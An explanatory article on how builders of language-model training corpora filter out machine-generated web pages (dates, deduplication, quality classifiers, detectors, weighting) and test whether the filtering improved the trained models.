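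## Filtering a training corpus and checking that it helped

To compare models trained with and without machine-generated pages, a corpus builder first needs a way to remove those pages. Most filters screen pages by date, source, format or quality, and only detectors test whether a machine wrote the text.

### Cut-off dates and trusted sources

The simplest way to avoid machine-generated text is to use only pages that Common Crawl saved before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The crawl date proves that the page existed by then, whereas few pages state a publication date and their owners can change it. The resulting corpus contains almost no machine-generated text, apart from older machine translation, but it has nothing about the past four years.

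Recent corpora include crawls made after ChatGPT's release. Ettinger and colleagues built Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, from 104 crawls up to the end of 2024. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus with crawls up to October 2025. Growth rates estimated by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of crawled pages were machine-generated or AI-edited by January 2025. The share in Dolma 3's raw data is probably lower, since most of its crawls predate ChatGPT.

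A builder who instead accepted text only from trusted sources would not have enough. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 3.7 billion of the 9.3 trillion tokens in Dolma 3's pool, or 0.04%.

Sites with the most links from other sites have less machine-generated text, but they don't make better training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM-Baseline corpus, compared several filters. A model trained on the top fifth of pages by PageRank scored 26.1 on a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The same model trained without that filter scored 27.5.

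Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, found that about half of the variation in pages' quality scores lies between sites, so sampling three pages from a site gives a fair idea of how the rest will score (a rank correlation of 0.53). The scores come from an automatic classifier, so the result doesn't show that high-scoring pages are good.

### Duplicates and templates

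Removing menus and footers is worthwhile whether a person or a machine wrote the page. In the *DataComp-LM* tests, models trained on main text extracted from the raw pages scored 24.1 or 24.5, depending on the extraction tool, compared with 20.7 for Common Crawl's ready-made plain text.

Ettinger and colleagues then discarded more than 95% of their documents before any quality classifier saw them.

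| Step in building Dolma 3 | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawls | 252.6 billion |
| Rules on spam, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |

Near-copies are usually found with MinHash, which estimates how many word sequences two documents share. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, describe their settings for a French and English corpus. They used sequences of 13 words and 16 groups of eight hashes (short numerical fingerprints), and two documents match if all eight hashes agree in at least one group. If *s* is the share of sequences that the documents have in common, then

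probability of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*^8)^16

MinHash matches two pages about 95% of the time if they share 80% of their sequences, and only 6% of the time if they share half. It therefore detects a product page copied with a new footer, but it would miss most of a set of 4,000 kettle guides in which a model made the same points in different words.

*MobileLLM-R2* (2026), whose corpus combines Dolma 3 with DCLM and other collections, also compares documents by meaning and removes near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.92. This step and the removal of exact copies together cut 11.6% of the tokens, mostly overlap between collections that come from Common Crawl. Comparing by meaning might catch reworded kettle guides, but it might also delete one of two honest reviews of the same kettle.

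Removing duplicates can make a corpus worse. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that removing them across all crawls at once left only 10% of one crawl from 2013, and that this 10% was worse training data than the deleted 90%. It contained more ads and incoherent lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and appear in many crawls, while junk appears once. The FineWeb team therefore removed duplicates within each crawl separately. Ettinger and colleagues removed them globally, but later repeated the documents that scored highest for quality.

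### Format rules and leftover chatbot phrases

Rules about format take little compute to apply, and a builder can test each one by training a model on the filtered text. The FineWeb team compared more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse version of the same crawl, picked 16 possible rules, trained a model with each rule applied, and kept three. These remove pages where few lines end in punctuation, where many characters sit in duplicated lines, or where most lines are very short. Together they cut about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

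A padded article written by a language model passes all three because its sentences are complete and correctly punctuated. *Anti-AI in the Wild* likewise concludes that public filtering pipelines keep documents based on their format, without checking whether the content is correct.

Rules can also search for phrases that a chatbot left behind. *LLMTrace* (2025), a dataset for training detectors, filtered out refusals such as "As a language model…". A page with such a phrase in its main text is very likely machine-generated, unless it's an article about chatbots. But most machine-generated pages have no such phrase, and how often one appears depends on the model. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) examined a benchmark for detectors and found 13,261 telltale openings in text from Claude Instant, but only eight in text from ChatGPT.

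When a phrase turns up, it's better to delete the whole page. Deleting only the phrase would leave the rest of the machine-generated text in the corpus and remove the best evidence of where it came from.

### How quality classifiers learn what to keep

Two classifiers have shaped many recent corpora. The FineWeb team built one to find educational pages:

1. Llama 3 70B, a large language model, scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions told it to focus on school-level knowledge, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.
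2. The team trained a much smaller model to predict these scores from the text, using 410,000 of the pages and keeping the rest for testing.
3. The small model scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time.
4. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion tokens.

Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised a model's accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on the ARC science questions.

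The DCLM classifier uses fastText, a simple, fast program that classifies a text by its words. It was trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, which came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and from popular explanations on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other half were random web pages. DCLM-Baseline keeps the 10% of pages that look most like the good examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on pages selected this way scored 41.0 on the 22 tasks, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia.

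The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both improve benchmark scores but choose mostly different pages. According to *Nemotron-CC* (2024), of the documents that at least one of them rated highly, only 10% were rated highly by both, 35.4% by FineWeb-Edu's alone and 54.4% by DCLM's alone. A page that one classifier rejects may therefore still be good training text.

The educational filter also shifts a corpus towards history, culture and teaching, and away from business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was better at predicting a collection of tweets in African American English than one trained on the educational pages, but worse at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers.

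### Why quality classifiers may favour machine-like prose

The DCLM classifier learns whatever features distinguish its good examples from ordinary web pages. Some of these features are probably useful, such as clear answers to questions. But many of the good examples are synthetic, so the classifier can also learn to reward language-model habits that don't help the reader. The random pages it learns to reject contain human writers' digressions, slang and odd layouts.

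FineWeb-Edu's classifier has a similar weakness for a different reason. It scores real web pages, but all its training scores came from a language model, and language models tend to give machine-like prose higher scores.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much style affects classifier scores by having a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar classifiers rose slightly more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages went from failing the threshold of 3 to passing it.

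A language model did all the rewriting, so the test can't separate a preference for Wikipedia's style from a preference for machine prose. Some of the higher scores may also be deserved, because rewritten pages made better training data in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. Having people rewrite some of the pages in the same style would help separate these explanations.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had students rate 100 pages by the classifier's criteria. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The sample contained the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

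Perplexity filters carry the same risk more directly, because they keep text that a language model predicts easily, and Binoculars treats such text as a sign of machine generation. A builder who used both would be removing some of the predictable text that the filter had favored. Even so, a perplexity filter raised the score from 27.5 to 29.0 in the *DataComp-LM* comparison.

A quality filter that scores machine-generated text higher than human text raises the machine-generated share of the corpus. Running a detector on samples taken before and after filtering would show whether this happens.

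### Quality filters and leaked test questions

Benchmark scores can make a quality filter look better than it is if the filter favors documents that contain benchmark questions. In October 2025, Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, among 99,965 web documents and ranked the whole set with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier put all 25 questions from MMLU and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K in the top 5%.

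If such a question has leaked onto the web, keeping only the top 5% makes it about 20 times as likely to be drawn for training. DCLM's usual 10% cutoff would make it about 10 times as likely. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, but the team's own classifier, which scores text for accuracy, clarity and general usefulness, gave them little advantage.

Thirty-five questions is a small sample, and each was a clean, separate document, whereas a leaked question on a real page may sit among adverts and comments. Godey and colleagues also searched actual training data. They found 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training corpus, which used the DCLM classifier, and 1% in its predecessor's, which didn't. The two corpora also differ in other ways, and some matches are stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?".

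Leaked test questions don't necessarily explain the higher scores. When the DCLM team removed the overlaps with MMLU that it could find and retrained the model, the MMLU score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. But that check could have missed reworded questions, so a fair test of a filter needs some questions that have never been online.

### Deleting the pages that a detector flags

Suppose a corpus has one billion pages and 24% of them are machine-generated, as in the estimate for August 2026. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.72 removes about 173 million of the 240 million machine-generated pages. The number of human-written pages it also removes depends on its false-positive rate. The table uses the rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on old English-only pages (4.5%) and old bilingual pages (28.5%).

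| False-positive rate | Machine-generated pages removed | Human-written pages removed | Pages left | Machine-generated share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 173 million | 34 million | 793 million | 8.5% |
| 28.5% | 173 million | 217 million | 611 million | 11.0% |

At the lower rate, the filter deletes one human-written page for every five machine-generated ones. At the higher rate, it deletes more human-written pages than machine-generated ones. Machine-generated pages then make up a larger share of what remains, because fewer human-written pages are left alongside the machine-generated ones the filter missed.

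About a quarter of the pages in the survey mixed English with another language. If the billion pages had the same mix and the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the other human-written pages, it would delete about 57 million human-written bilingual pages and 25 million others, so bilingual communities would lose a much larger share of their writing than others would.

Other losses depend on the detector. Binoculars would wrongly remove more short pages, university pages and famous texts. Any detector that also flags AI-edited text will remove pages by people who had a model correct their English. The 24% includes such pages, so removing them would count as a success.

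Small sites are especially at risk from filtering because they have the largest share of machine-generated text. The least-linked sites in the survey include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. If their owners now use chatbots, a filter may remove the only page about a local subject, even when its facts are correct.

### Removing whole sites

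Combining evidence from several pages of a site greatly reduces the number of human-written sites mistaken for machine-generated ones. He, Govindan and colleagues found that 20.9% of the sites they could classify from the first seven months of 2026 were mostly machine-generated, up from 2.0% in late 2022. These sites were more likely than others to sell something and less likely to be personal, so removing them would leave many of the pages that a corpus builder wants.

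The method needs 15 pages of prose from each site, and only about 9% of the 1.3 million sites in the original sample had that many. For the rest, the builder would have to rely on classifying pages individually or leave them unfiltered. The cheap version also misses sites written by several of the newest models, and a mistake about a site affects every page on it.

### Choosing pages by their odds of being human-written

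A builder can also use a detector's score to weight texts rather than delete them. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, drew training texts at random but gave those that looked human-written a better chance. If *q* is the detector's probability that a machine wrote a text, its weight is proportional to (1 − *q*)^*b*, where *b* controls how strict the selection is. A text with a *q* of 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with a *q* of 0.9 when *b* = 1, and 81 times as likely when *b* = 2.

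They tested this on two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). In each of nine rounds, they trained the original model on a mixture of Wikipedia text and text from the previous round's model. When half the mixture was human text, weighted selection lowered perplexity by 1.5% to 4.5% in three of the four set-ups, compared with training on everything. In the fourth, where GPT-2's output had deteriorated most, it lowered perplexity by 26%.

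Weighted selection did better than a perfect detector that removed all the synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that some synthetic text is useful. They may be right, but the models also trained for different lengths of time. The weighted method drew 1.5 times as many texts as the mixture contained, or three times the number of human texts. Longer training could explain part of its lead over both the perfect detector and training on everything.

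The experiment shows that an imperfect detector can help when models learn repeatedly from poor output. It's weaker evidence for filtering a web crawl, since the models were small and had already been pretrained. Detection was also easy, because the text from the unfiltered models became more recognizable with each round. Even with weighting, a bilingual page that a detector confidently misjudges will hardly ever be sampled.

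### Scoring a whole corpus with SynthSentry

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring batches of documents instead of single pages. The score measures how far a batch differs from older human text in the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The corpus builder then removes the batches with the worst scores.

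The published tests don't show that this kind of filtering works. In the main test, the "contaminated" text came from six repetitive templates written by hand. Vocabulary alone had a correlation of 0.97 with the amount of contamination, compared with 0.93 for the combined score. But templates repeat words much more than real chatbots do. In *SlopBench*, all 18 models had a more varied vocabulary than the human writers, so on real web text this statistic could rate human writing as more contaminated than machine-generated text.

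Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing batches helps a model. They mixed eight invented facts into a tiny corpus that was 70% contaminated and trained a small model on it. The model learned all or nearly all of the facts without any filtering, so filtering could improve recall little, if at all. Removing 75% of the batches deleted some of the facts, and the model then recalled only five or six of the eight.

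The paper states these limits and notes that it still lacks a comparison with existing detectors and a test on text from several generations of models. It also reports that computing the full score takes at least 3,700 hours on one processor core per billion tokens, which rules out that version for a corpus of trillions. Its most useful idea is to set a separate threshold for each kind of text using older human-written examples, which a corpus builder can do with any detector.

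### The comparison that decides

None of these filters is worth using unless it produces a better model. Suppose a builder has 100 billion tokens and a filter that keeps 80 billion. The test needs three training sets:

- **Filtered:** the 80 billion tokens that the filter keeps.
- **Randomly thinned:** 80 billion tokens drawn at random from the original 100 billion.
- **Unfiltered:** all 100 billion.

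The builder trains the same small model on each set, with the same settings for 100 billion tokens, so training repeats part of the two smaller sets. The filtered and thinned sets are the same size, so any difference between their models must come from which pages the filter chose. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models shows whether better pages make up for having fewer of them. When testing a detector, the builder should thin each language and type of site by the same share as the detector did. Otherwise the result may only show the effect of having, for example, fewer shop pages.

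Small models are a reasonable guide to how well a filter will work for larger ones. When the DCLM team ranked ten ways of choosing data, scores from 1-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with those from 7-billion-parameter models. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that large enough models did better without filtering, so the builder should test the filter at two or three model sizes to see whether its advantage shrinks. The builder should also repeat each run with a different random seed, because a gain smaller than the difference between seeds is not evidence that the filter helped.

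Three measurements matter most.

The builder should measure the trained models' loss on human text, including pages from before 2022 and newer writing by people who can say how they produced it. This text mustn't overlap with the training sets, and the builder mustn't use a detector to choose it, because that would leave out the human writing that the detector wrongly deletes. The builder should report the loss separately for each language, dialect and type of site.

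Questions that test **rare knowledge** should cover facts that appear on only a few pages of the unfiltered corpus. If a fact appears on two human-written pages and the filter's mistakes are independent, the filter deletes both pages 0.2% of the time at a false-positive rate of 4.5%, and 8% of the time at 28.5%. The filter is more likely to delete both if they share a site template that triggers the detector. Small models often do no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so Ettinger and colleagues measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer.

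**Diversity.** The builder has each model continue the same passages many times and compares the range of wording and subjects with that of human continuations. The aim is a score close to the human one, because incoherent text can score higher. In experiments by Drayson and colleagues, one collapsed GPT-2 scored 99.8 for diversity because its output had become incoherent, compared with 88.8 for human text.

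Reading some pages before training anything also helps. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes inspecting the 25 highest-ranked and 25 lowest-ranked samples for each classifier, and the samples whose rank changed most between classifiers.

These are signs of a bad filter:

- The filtered model is no better than the randomly thinned one.
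- Benchmark scores rise, but the loss on human text doesn't fall.
- Average loss falls, but loss on a dialect or accuracy on rare facts gets worse.
- A detector deletes many pages from before ChatGPT, or far more from one language or type of site than from others.
- A page passes after a language model rewords it without adding anything.
- The machine-generated share goes up after quality filtering.
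- People who read samples without knowing the filter's verdict prefer the deleted pages.
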